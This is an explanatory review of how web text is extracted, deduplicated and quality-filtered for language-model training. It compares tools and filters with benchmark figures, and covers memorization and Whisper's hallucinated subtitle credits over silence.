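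When Dripper simplifies a page, it deletes styling written into individual tags, including any that hides a passage from visitors. This makes spam harder to remove, because the model must then recognise hidden casino links by their words and position alone.

To test Dripper, Liu and colleagues built WebMainBench, 7,809 web pages on which people marked the main text. Nine tenths are random Common Crawl pages, and the rest come from popular sites. The score is based on the five-word sequences that the extracted text shares with the marked text. It balances precision and recall, and a perfect match scores 1. The researchers also used WCEB, a collection of older test sets.

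| Extractor | WebMainBench | WCEB |
|---|---|---|
| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.783 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| jusText | 0.478 | 0.693 |

Dripper leads Trafilatura by 24 points on WebMainBench, its developers' own test set, but by only three on the older one. WebMainBench has more of the difficult pages that motivated Dripper, such as forums, where Dripper scored 0.854 and Trafilatura 0.577. But the same team wrote the rules for what counts as main text and the instructions for labelling the training data, so part of the 24-point lead may reflect agreement with the team's definition. The smaller lead is probably a better guide for a corpus that is mostly articles.

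MinerU-HTML is a closely related extractor from the same laboratory in Shanghai. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 0.818 on a slightly larger version of WebMainBench, with 7,887 pages, while Trafilatura scored 0.636. On WCEB, the scores were 0.800 and 0.783. The paper also reports how accurately each tool preserved code, formulas and table structure on 545 pages. For code, MinerU-HTML scored 0.91, Trafilatura 0.13 and Resiliparse 0.06. In the same order, the scores were 0.94, 0.61 and 0.68 for formulas, and 0.74, 0.34 and 0.02 for table structure.

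Trafilatura scores far higher than Resiliparse on table extraction, but the models that Li and colleagues trained did much better with Resiliparse's tables. Resiliparse loses points on structure because it does not mark rows and columns. A model can apparently learn from cells separated by spaces, as long as the extracted text includes the cells. An extraction score is therefore a poor substitute for training a small model on the output.

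Running even a small model on a whole crawl takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues report processing about three pages per second on one A100 processor. Ma and colleagues reduce the work by grouping pages built from the same template. They label one page in each group and turn the labels into rules for the others, so the model has to process only 0.4% of pages. This may fail on hacked sites, because rules learned from a clean page may not cover links that an intruder added to another page.

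Researchers used the text extractor MinerU-HTML to build AICC, a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens. To compare it with another extractor, Trafilatura, they ran both on the same two Common Crawl snapshots and filtered the results identically. They then trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 62 billion tokens from each version. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 50.8% with MinerU-HTML and 49.7% with Trafilatura. Most of the gain was in general knowledge, which rose by 1.9 points, while reasoning and reading comprehension rose by less than half a point each.

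The Dripper paper reports averages identical to two decimal places, so the two papers almost certainly describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence. The size of the lead is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues tested both models 15 times during training, and the results ranged from a 1.9-point lead for MinerU-HTML to a tiny lead for Trafilatura.

They also had a language model compare 10,000 pairs of extracted pages, and estimated from its choices that it would prefer the MinerU-HTML version 72% of the time. But it mostly chose the longer version, so this is weak evidence that the MinerU-HTML text is cleaner.

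### ReScraper joins extraction and cleaning

Even a perfect extractor leaves some noise inside the main text and keeps pages that aren't worth training on. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) uses one 0.6-billion-parameter model both to extract the main text and to address these two problems. The model receives a page's visible text with numbered lines and lists the lines to drop as boilerplate. It then keeps the remaining text as it is, trims it further, rewrites it or deletes the whole page. It learned extraction from Dripper's output and the other operations from two other models.

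Yu and colleagues tested ReScraper's extraction on about 5,000 pages held out from training, rather than on WebMainBench. Its output closely matched Dripper's, and a language model rated the two nearly equal. These results show that ReScraper learned to imitate Dripper, but they do not show how often both make the same mistake.

For the training test, the researchers ran ReScraper and several other pipelines on 18 million Common Crawl pages and trained models of three sizes on the output. Each model's score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

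| Model size | ReScraper | Best other pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.153 | 0.147 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.273 | 0.262 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.318 | 0.307 |

Over five training runs with the smallest models, ReScraper's score had a standard deviation of 0.004, and its worst run still beat the best run of UltraX, a competing cleaning model.

Better extraction doesn't explain this lead. Without its rewritten pages, ReScraper scored 0.252 at the middle size, below UltraX's 0.262. Yu and colleagues also paired Resiliparse, Trafilatura, jusText and Dripper with the same cleaning rules. The four scores differed by up to 0.019 for the smallest models but by no more than 0.003 at the middle size. Such a small difference fits poorly with the one-point gain that Ma and colleagues found, although the two teams used different filters and benchmarks. It is still unclear whether replacing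 Trafilatura with a model is worthwhile for general benchmarks, but the case for doing so is stronger for a corpus that needs code, formulas or forum discussions.

If a developer does want to use a model, ReScraper takes less computing time than Dripper to run on every page. It needed 494 hours of H200 processor time for the 18 million pages, compared with 1,366 for Dripper.

### What each failure leaves in the corpus

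Most extraction errors are easy to recognise in a sample of the corpus. Yu and colleagues show a page about Presidio County, Texas, in which Resiliparse kept "Jump to: navigation, search" and a list of other counties, some of them run together. Short lines that recur across a site, and long runs of names without punctuation, usually mean that the extractor kept a menu. In a worse case, Resiliparse kept a news page's list of trending headlines but left out the article, so the result looks like a page of news but contains only headlines.

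Damaged tables and lists leave different traces. On a page about the Cessna Citation Sovereign, Resiliparse merged a table's year of first flight, number built and other figures into "200222522528". A model can't recover the facts from this string and may learn false ones. On a page of MySQL documentation, Resiliparse dropped the list of steps, so "For example:" is followed directly by "Prev Up Next". Searching for lines that end in a colon with nothing after them is a quick way to check for lost lists.

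Extraction tools can miss tables entirely. Liu and Srikanth tested the extractor Trafilatura on five sites with many tables, using a language model's extraction as the reference. Trafilatura scored 0.46 out of 1 overall and recovered nothing from the financial tables on one site. A reader of the corpus would see ordinary text and not know that the figures were missing.

Comments are harder to judge, because developers disagree about whether they belong in the main text. WebMainBench includes them and excludes only the usernames and timestamps. This makes sense for question-and-answer sites, where the replies are the most useful part and dropping them leaves questions without answers. But an extractor that does well on this benchmark will also tend to keep comment spam, since spam comments occupy the same kind of block as real ones. Stray usernames, dates and "reply" buttons in the extracted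 text are a sign that it contains comments, which may include spam.

Extraction and length rules can combine to remove short pages. If a page consists mostly of a table and the extractor drops it, the remaining sentences may fall below the minimum length, and the next filter removes the page. Of the documents Yu and colleagues examined, only 2.8% were under 100 tokens long after filtering with the widely used rules from the RefinedWeb corpus, compared with 10.5% after ReScraper. Some short pages, such as error messages, should be removed, but a length rule also removes good definitions and brief answers.

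Checking a corpus for lost text requires the original crawl, because a sample from the finished corpus would reveal only the boilerplate that the extractor kept. A reviewer can draw a few hundred raw pages at random and compare their HTML with what reached the corpus.

### How leftover boilerplate and markup affect a model

The most direct evidence on boilerplate comes from Yu and colleagues, who switched off ReScraper's extraction step and left its other operations on. The score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.273 to 0.228, or by 16.6%. No other operation had as large an effect on the score. *DataComp-LM* had also reported a gain from replacing Common Crawl's plain-text files.

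The drop probably has more than one cause. Without extraction, the corpus grew from 7.4 to 14.1 billion tokens, but the training budget stayed at 28.8 billion. The model therefore trained on each article about twice instead of four times, and much of its training text was menus and footers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training less on articles from any harm that boilerplate does by itself. It also measured only capability, so it doesn't show whether the model inserted menu text into its answers.

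Markup is a less obvious leftover. Freeburg, an independent researcher, counted headings, list markers and similar markup in public corpora. They appeared in 4% of documents in C4, 22% in FineWeb, 27% in DCLM and about 70% in a collection of converted PDF files used for Olmo 3.

Freeburg then tested whether such signs affect how well a model predicts the text that follows. He prepared 21 books and other long works in up to three versions, one with chapter headings marked in Markdown, one with the same headings as plain lines, and one with no headings. Five base models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, predicted the same passages of ordinary prose from later in each work.

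Changing the markup made no measurable difference to any of the five models. Deleting the headings made the later prose very slightly harder for all of them to predict, raising the loss by 0.0002 to 0.0006 nats per byte. At about four bytes per token, that is at most about 0.002 nats per token, whereas a token to which the model gives a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 nats.

The experiments found a small effect on prediction, but in a separate test the models did not add headings when they continued prose that had none. The experiments did not cover menus, advertising or how assistants behave after post-training.

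The result is a reason not to discard every short line when cleaning web pages. C4's developers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which removes most menus but also nearly all headings. Freeburg proposes training on copies of a text with and without headings, rather than always keeping them, because he suspects that a model learns more about the structure of a long text if it has to work out for itself where one part ends. His results can't show whether this would help, because the five models had finished their training before he tested them.

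## Removing repeated text and what models learn from repetition

Extraction handles each page separately, so it misses text that repeats across thousands of pages, which is a strong sign of junk. A site puts the same footer on every page. A spammer who wants to rank in searches for every town in a country writes one page and has a program fill in the town names. People seldom write the same long sentence by chance, so text that appears many times usually comes from a template or was copied.

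Spam and boilerplate are among the most repeated text in C4. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times, although C4's developers had already tried to remove duplicates. The sentence promotes wedding designs and includes the words "brilliant ideas would be perfect if it can be applied in real". A notice from wallpaper download pages occurred 40,340 times. On some sites every page was a near copy of another, including all 1,786 pages of keywordsking.com. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives two other typical cases, placeholder text for search engines and licences that differ only in a few names.

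Repeated text is not always junk. About 14% of the pages in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, were near copies of other pages, compared with 3% in C4, largely because many news sites run the same article.

### Finding long shared strings

Comparing every page in C4 with every other would take about 67 quadrillion comparisons. Lee and colleagues avoid this by joining all the pages into one long string and sorting its suffixes. A suffix is everything from one position to the end, so "banana" has six: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. In alphabetical order they are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Sorting puts suffixes that start alike next to each other, so a program only has to compare each suffix with the next. "Ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. The sorted list, called a suffix array, stores only the starting positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3).

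The program cuts any shared string of at least 50 tokens from one of the pages and keeps the rest of that page. Lee and colleagues checked 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length to be cautious. The method removed 7.2% of C4's tokens. Lee and colleagues warn that it can also remove a credit to a text's author, because credits recur on many pages.

A long minimum match length keeps deduplication from removing ordinary phrases, but it also leaves short boilerplate in place. A template in which a name changes every 30 words may contain no 50-token match.

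### Finding near copies with MinHash

Near deduplication compares whole pages. It treats a page as the set of all its runs of five consecutive words, and measures the similarity of two pages by the Jaccard index:

J = runs on both pages / runs on either page

MinHash estimates J without comparing the full sets. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Every run on either page is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two pages get the same minimum only if the run with that number is on both pages, which has probability J.

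Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, calculate 112 such minimums per page, each with a different hash function, and divide them into 14 bands of 8. Two pages count as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. With r numbers in a band, the chance that a given band agrees is Jʳ. The chance that none of the b bands agrees is (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ, so:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

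If two pages have a Jaccard similarity of 0.75, all 8 hashes in a given band match with probability 0.10, and at least one of the 14 bands matches with probability 0.77. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes, which separates similar from dissimilar pages more sharply but requires 9,000 hash functions.

| Similarity J | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
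| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The 5% in the first row matters because matches form chains. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three join one cluster, and the program keeps one of them at random. On a site with 1,000 short articles and a long shared footer, this could merge hundreds of different articles into one cluster. Removing footers first prevents this. Lee and colleagues also checked each match with a slower, more exact comparison.

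Deduplication usually catches a copy with one small edit but misses most copies with edits throughout, which is how spam that swaps in synonyms gets past it. A 100-word page has 96 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, which leaves J at 0.90 and makes a match almost certain. Changing every tenth word alters 50 runs, which lowers J to 0.32 and the chance of a match to about 0.1%.

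Many copies also survive because developers split a large corpus into parts and deduplicate each part separately. *DataComp-LM* reports that, for a version of RefinedWeb processed in 16 parts, a single MinHash pass over the whole corpus would have removed another 45% of the pages.

### Models copy the text they have seen most often

Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt and additional passages from prompts taken from duplicated training pages. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token string that occurs word for word in the training data.

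| Training data | Copied, no prompt | Copied, prompt from a duplicated page |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 35.9% |
| C4 without near copies | 0.19% | 3.3% |
| C4 without long shared strings | 0.14% | 5.7% |

Deduplication cut unprompted copying by a factor of 10 to 14, and the models predicted other text at least as well as before. Most of the copied passages were advertisements. One was a contractor's sales pitch, including a telephone number, that appeared 5,497 times in C4.

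Deduplication reduced memorization least for the most repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models on text that had been frequent in the original C4. Exact deduplication lowered the share that the model had memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for strings with fewer than 35 copies, but it did not help for strings with more than about 100 copies. The paper explains this by arguing that any method fast enough for a large corpus misses some copies, so a string with thousands of copies can lose most of them and still be frequent.

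Later work suggests that the near copies left behind matter almost as much as exact ones. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that a near copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, models can piece together a memory from partly overlapping passages, and they memorize simple, predictable text more easily. Both findings apply to boilerplate, which is simple and predictable and recurs in partly overlapping versions. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that tests should count near copies of training text as training text. By that standard, the word-for-word test of Lee and colleagues underestimates how much their models had memorized. Larger models also memorize text after fewer repetitions, according to a review of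 earlier studies in *FictionalQA* (2025).

### How a small repeated share can harm the whole model

Repetition can also make a model perform worse on text unrelated to the repeated passages. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition.

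Repeating data a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times. The damage peaked in between, at about the point where the model could predict the repeated text almost perfectly. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model can barely memorize a sample of this size and uses much of its capacity to do so. The ability to copy text within a prompt suffered most. With 3% repeated data, the worst-affected models did only as well as models a third their size on a paragraph repeated 11 times, though on general text they lost at most 15% in effective size.

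The harmful number of repeats depends on model size. At 122 repeats, models with fewer than 100 million parameters showed almost no damage, while those with around a billion were damaged most. A test on a small model can therefore miss the harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), which studied repetition of an entire dataset, also found that the penalty for repetition grows faster than the number of repeats and rises more steeply for larger models.

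These experiments repeated ordinary text, not boilerplate. The wedding sentence is too rare to have this effect by itself, since its copies total 3.7 million words in a corpus of 177 billion tokens. Menus and footers together could reach the shares that Hernandez and colleagues tested if extraction leaves many of them in the text.

### Whisper writes subtitle credits over silence

The clearest case of a model reproducing boilerplate comes from speech recognition. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-to-text model, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). These transcripts contain "unspoken supplementary text" (*Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, 2026), such as the name of the person who made the subtitles.

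Radford and colleagues cut their training audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the transcript for that time. If a subtitle credit appears over a silent ending, the pair trains the model to write a credit when there is no speech. They removed near-duplicate transcripts, but thousands of different transcripts can end with the same credit without being near duplicates. The credit is also far too short to be found by a search for shared strings of at least 50 tokens.

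In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 301,317 files of noise, silence and other non-speech audio. It wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs, "thanks for watching" 10.3%, and "subtitles by the amara org community" 0.5%. People say the first two aloud in videos, so the subtitle credit is better evidence that the model learned from text nobody spoke. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), Whisper added a German subtitle credit to the end of the transcript for one of 16 interviews.

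OpenAI has not published Whisper's training transcripts, so outsiders can't count the phrases in them. But Radford and colleagues traced a similar fault to the transcripts. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names because many transcripts include them, though the audio rarely reveals them. Briefly training the model further on transcripts without names stopped this.

Published rates for the same model vary widely, partly because researchers count different things:

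| Study | Audio without speech | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 mixed files | letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 silent clips | words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | the same clips | any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 city sounds | any output left after Whisper's own silence check | 76.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | the same city sounds | any output | 99.97% |

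The figures in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) show how much the definition matters. All these tests use audio with no speech. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which about 1% of transcripts of real speech contained invented phrases or sentences.

The simplest fix is to remove silence before Whisper processes the recording. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with other sounds added before or after it. Whisper's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, was 105%. Running a speech detector first lowered it to 8.0%. Deleting repeated fragments and a list of common invented phrases from the output lowered it to 17.1%, and combining both methods lowered it to 6.5%. A phrase list will also delete a listed phrase, such as "thanks for watching", when someone really says it.

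Other researchers change the model itself. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, switched off three of the 20 attention heads (components that draw on earlier text) in each layer of Whisper's text-writing part. This lowered the rate of invented text on city sounds from 99.97% to 24.1%. Retraining only those heads on noise with blank transcripts lowered it to 15.5% and hardly affected normal speech, but retraining the whole text-writing part made the model output nothing, even for speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, avoid retraining by subtracting a pattern associated with invented text from the model's internal activity, only when Whisper already detects probable silence. The average rate over three model sizes and three sets of sounds fell from 31.3% to 3.7%, but the method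 also rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech, depending on the model and test set.

Zolkepli argues that training on silence alone teaches a model to suppress phrases even when someone says them. One such model wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips. But on synthesized recordings of phrases that Whisper is known to invent, it recovered only 41% of the phrases, compared with 70% for the original Whisper. He therefore added synthetic recordings of the invented phrases to the training data, so that the same words appeared both as an error and as a correct answer. His best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips, down from 26, and recovered 83% of the synthesized test phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of real-world clips without voices, and its accuracy across 58 languages fell.

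A text model without a prompt is in much the same position as Whisper given silent audio, and Lee and colleagues' models produced advertisements when unprompted. But a chatbot nearly always has a prompt, so Whisper's rates don't predict how often it will produce boilerplate.

### Why removing more copies made FineWeb worse

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing copies across all 96 of their crawls would improve the corpus. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, dropping any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of the result scored little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of those scored much higher, matching a model trained on RefinedWeb.

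To find out why, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 crawl and another on the text they had removed, which they first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

A good page often stays online for years, so crawlers fetch it many times, while a spam page may vanish after one crawl. Suppose 1,000 good pages each appear in 50 crawls and 1,000 spam pages each appear in one. Good pages make up 98% of the copies before deduplication, but only half once a program keeps one copy of each page. The effect is stronger in an old crawl, because thekept copies of the good pages are in newer crawls while the spam remains. Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mostly by removing copies from clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and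 that thinning clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

This result concerns benchmark scores, not copying. The test models were also trained on only 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the separately deduplicated corpus, so their training data included few of the remaining copies. A model trained for longer would see more of these copies and could memorize more of them.

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a compromise used to build a multilingual successor to FineWeb. The developers removed duplicate pages across all crawls in each language, then used each page's original number of copies to decide how often to repeat it in training. This gives long-lived pages back some of their weight, regardless of which crawl each copy came from. But link farms and networks of copied propaganda can also produce high counts, so the count is a useful sign of quality only alongside a check of the text itself.

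## Scoring pages for quality and how much junk a model can bear

Deduplication leaves behind junk that occurs only once. To remove it, developers use quality filters, which are either rules based on features a program can count or trained classifiers. Together, these filters discard most of a crawl, so developers have to weigh the harm from junk against the value of the text removed along with it.

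### Rules about words, lines and repetition

C4's developers wrote some of the most widely copied rules for filtering web text. Their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), describes the plain text that Common Crawl supplies as mostly gibberish and boilerplate, such as menus and error messages. DeepMind published another influential set of rules in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its paper on the model Gopher. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists both sets.

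| Feature | C4 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | at least 5 sentences per page and 3 words per line | 50 to 100,000 words per page |
| Line endings | keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | drop pages where over 30% of lines end in an ellipsis |
| Words | drop pages with any word from a list of obscene words | average word length of 3 to 10 characters; at least 80% of words contain a letter |
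| Common words | no rule | at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with" |
| Symbols | drop pages with a curly bracket | at most one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words |
| Lists | no rule | drop pages where over 90% of lines start with a bullet point |

C4 removes pages that contain a curly bracket because the character is common in programming languages and rare in prose. The rule also removes a tutorial that quotes a single line of code. Gopher's common-word rule catches pages that a language identifier accepts as English but that contain no sentences. A list of casino names would fail it, and a parts catalogue might too. *FineWeb2* adapts this rule to other languages by counting every word above a set frequency as common, because German, for example, uses "der", "die" and "das" where English uses only "the". For some languages, the first lists included English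 words because the Wikipedia text used to count word frequencies contained so much English.

Gopher's developers also set 13 limits on repetition within a page. A page fails if duplicates make up more than 30% of its lines, if its most frequent two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of its characters, or if repeated ten-word passages account for more than 10%. The limits are stricter for longer passages, which are less likely to recur by chance. The limits still allow a lot of keyword stuffing. On a page of 3,000 characters, or about 500 words, "online casino" could appear 46 times without exceeding the two-word limit, as long as the words around it varied.

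The Gopher team tested its rules by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5-gigabyte samples. Applying the rules greatly improved the model's predictions on all three test collections, compared with training on the raw extracted text. The team decided against ranking pages by the probability an existing model assigned them, partly because repetitive text gets a high probability.

Filtering rules differ greatly in how much text they remove. Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one by one and found that the line-ending rule gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, but removed about 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%, so FineWeb uses those and leaves out the line-ending rule.

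Penedo and colleagues then designed new rules from data instead of intuition. They already had two versions of the 2013 crawl, a poor one deduplicated against all other crawls and a better one deduplicated by itself. They compared more than 50 statistics between the two and looked for values that were more common in the poor version. This gave them 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training models. The three they kept drop a page if:

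- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the benchmark score by about 1%.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* also describes rules for single lines. The filter removed lines that were mostly capital letters, contained only a number or a single word, or were counters such as "3 likes". If the flagged lines held more than 5% of a page's words, the filter dropped the whole page, so a good article can be lost because the extractor kept its menu.

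*FLUX* (2026) reports that current pipelines share this general design and differ mainly in how much they discard. Strict filtering rules can make up for differences in extraction. The Blu-WERP corpus was ahead of DCLM after extraction, but filtering each corpus with its own rules removed most of this lead.

All these rules favour complete sentences, ordinary words and moderate length, so they all pass a well-written fake review but may reject a poem or a bus timetable.

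### Classifiers and their idea of good text

The developer trains a classifier to tell a reference set of good examples from ordinary web text, then uses it to score every page and keeps those above a threshold. The reference set determines what counts as quality. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that GPT-3's developers used web pages linked by Reddit users, books and Wikipedia as their reference set, and discarded about 98.7% of their crawl data.

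*DataComp-LM* used a different reference set to filter its corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Its classifier, fastText, is a simple program that scores a page by its single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Half of the classifier's roughly 400,000 training examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random pages that had passed the RefinedWeb rules. DCLM-Baseline consists of the 10% of pages that scored highest.

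They compared this classifier with other ways of choosing among pages that had passed the rules, using models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Selection after the rules | Combined benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Asking a language model whether a page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

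Selecting pages by PageRank, which helped search engines greatly, did worse than no selection. Many links to a page show that people find it useful to visit, but a shop's home page can be useful and still contain little for a model to learn from.

The reference set mattered more than the method. With 7-billion-parameter models, the instruction and forum examples produced a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia and 37.5 for a mix similar to GPT-3's. Loosening the threshold from 10% to 20% of pages lowered the score to 38.7.

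To build FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, Penedo and colleagues asked the large language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour technical abstracts. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. The result has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb. A cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

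A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a test of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model of the same size trained on FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, research papers and code, but worse at predicting broad web text and forum discussions. The FineWeb-Edu filter strongly favoured education and history and cut back on business, law, film and travel. It selected for the kind of knowledge that these benchmarks test, which is only one sense of quality.

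The developers did not train either classifier on labelled examples of spam. DCLM's classifier favours text that sounds like a clear answer to a question, and FineWeb-Edu's favours text that sounds like a lesson. A friendly article called "How do casino bonuses work?" could score well on DCLM's classifier even if it exists only to carry links.

### How much of a crawl survives

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied some of DCLM's filters to a random sample of raw Common Crawl text and counted the remaining tokens:

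| Filter applied to the raw text | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rules alone | 45.3% |
| English text alone | 28.2% |
| All RefinedWeb rules, including the three above | 13% |
| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

Out of 1,000 raw tokens, 282 are in pages that the language identifier accepts as English. Of these, 130 survive the other RefinedWeb rules, and 21 survive deduplication and the classifier.

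These shares do not measure spam. The language filter mostly removes text in other languages, whether good or bad, and the classifier drops many honest pages because others resemble its reference set more. The last figure also depends on the size of the crawl, presumably because a small sample has fewer duplicates to remove. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens from a full pool of 240 trillion, or 1.6%.

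### Classifiers work largely by removing bad text

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier helps by finding text like its reference set. They used several reference sets to score pages from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the highest-scoring pages. They varied the share of pages they kept, but always kept enough to train without repeating data.

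With most reference sets, stricter selection raised accuracy on the easier part of ARC. But as selection became stricter, the models' loss on the reference set itself fell at first and then rose, which suggests that the selected text did not keep becoming more like that set. For two sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set worse than models trained on the unfiltered corpus.

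The explanation lies in what a classifier's score measures. An ideal classifier that has seen equal numbers of both kinds of example gives a page x the score:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref is how common such a page is in the reference set, and p_web is how common it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while proofs make up 1% and 0.1%. Recipes are more common in the reference set, but they score 0.67 while proofs score 0.91. The classifier gives higher scores to pages that are rare on the ordinary web, which contains a lot of junk.

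In effect, the classifier also filters the reference set. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into tenths by score, they found that as selection became stricter, prediction steadily improved for the top tenth and became much worse for the bottom tenth. The top tenth also most resembled the benchmark questions. A selection method that imitated a whole reference set of curated answers gave better predictions of that set but lower benchmark accuracy.

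They also tested whether it is better to train on the reference set itself when there is enough of it. They used the top 20% of the web corpus as a large reference set, trained a classifier on it, and kept the top 1% of pages by the new scores. A model trained on this 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set. Stricter filtering can therefore beat a plentiful reference set, but this reference set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment is weak evidence about books or edited articles. In a more direct test in *DataComp-LM*, adding Wikipedia, books and other selected sources to C4 raised the benchmark score from 23.7 to 25.9, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9.

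Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether classifier scores measure quality in a more general sense. For comparison, they damaged text in a controlled way by shuffling the tokens of some pages. Models trained on less damaged text were usually better even at predicting the more damaged text. Training on text with higher classifier scores gave no such advantage on lower-scoring text, which suggests that the scores capture style and topic more than quality. The researchers conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad data at scale, and advise against using it to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

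### Junk can crowd out facts

Benchmark gains from filtering don't show how junk does its damage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with artificial text in which they controlled every fact. They generated biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer, and measured how much of this information a model stored. Without junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter if training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if it presented each fact 100 times. (A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

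They then made seven eighths of the training text junk. The junk consisted of biographies drawn from 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared even once. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, which now took eight times as much training. They compared the useful facts stored with what a model stored after 100 exposures without junk:

| Junk | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful facts stored |
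|---|---|---|
| Varied | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| Varied | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Varied | 600 | about 2/3 |
| Varied | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Varied, with a marker on useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Varied, with a marker on useful text | 300 | the same |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people | 100 | the same |

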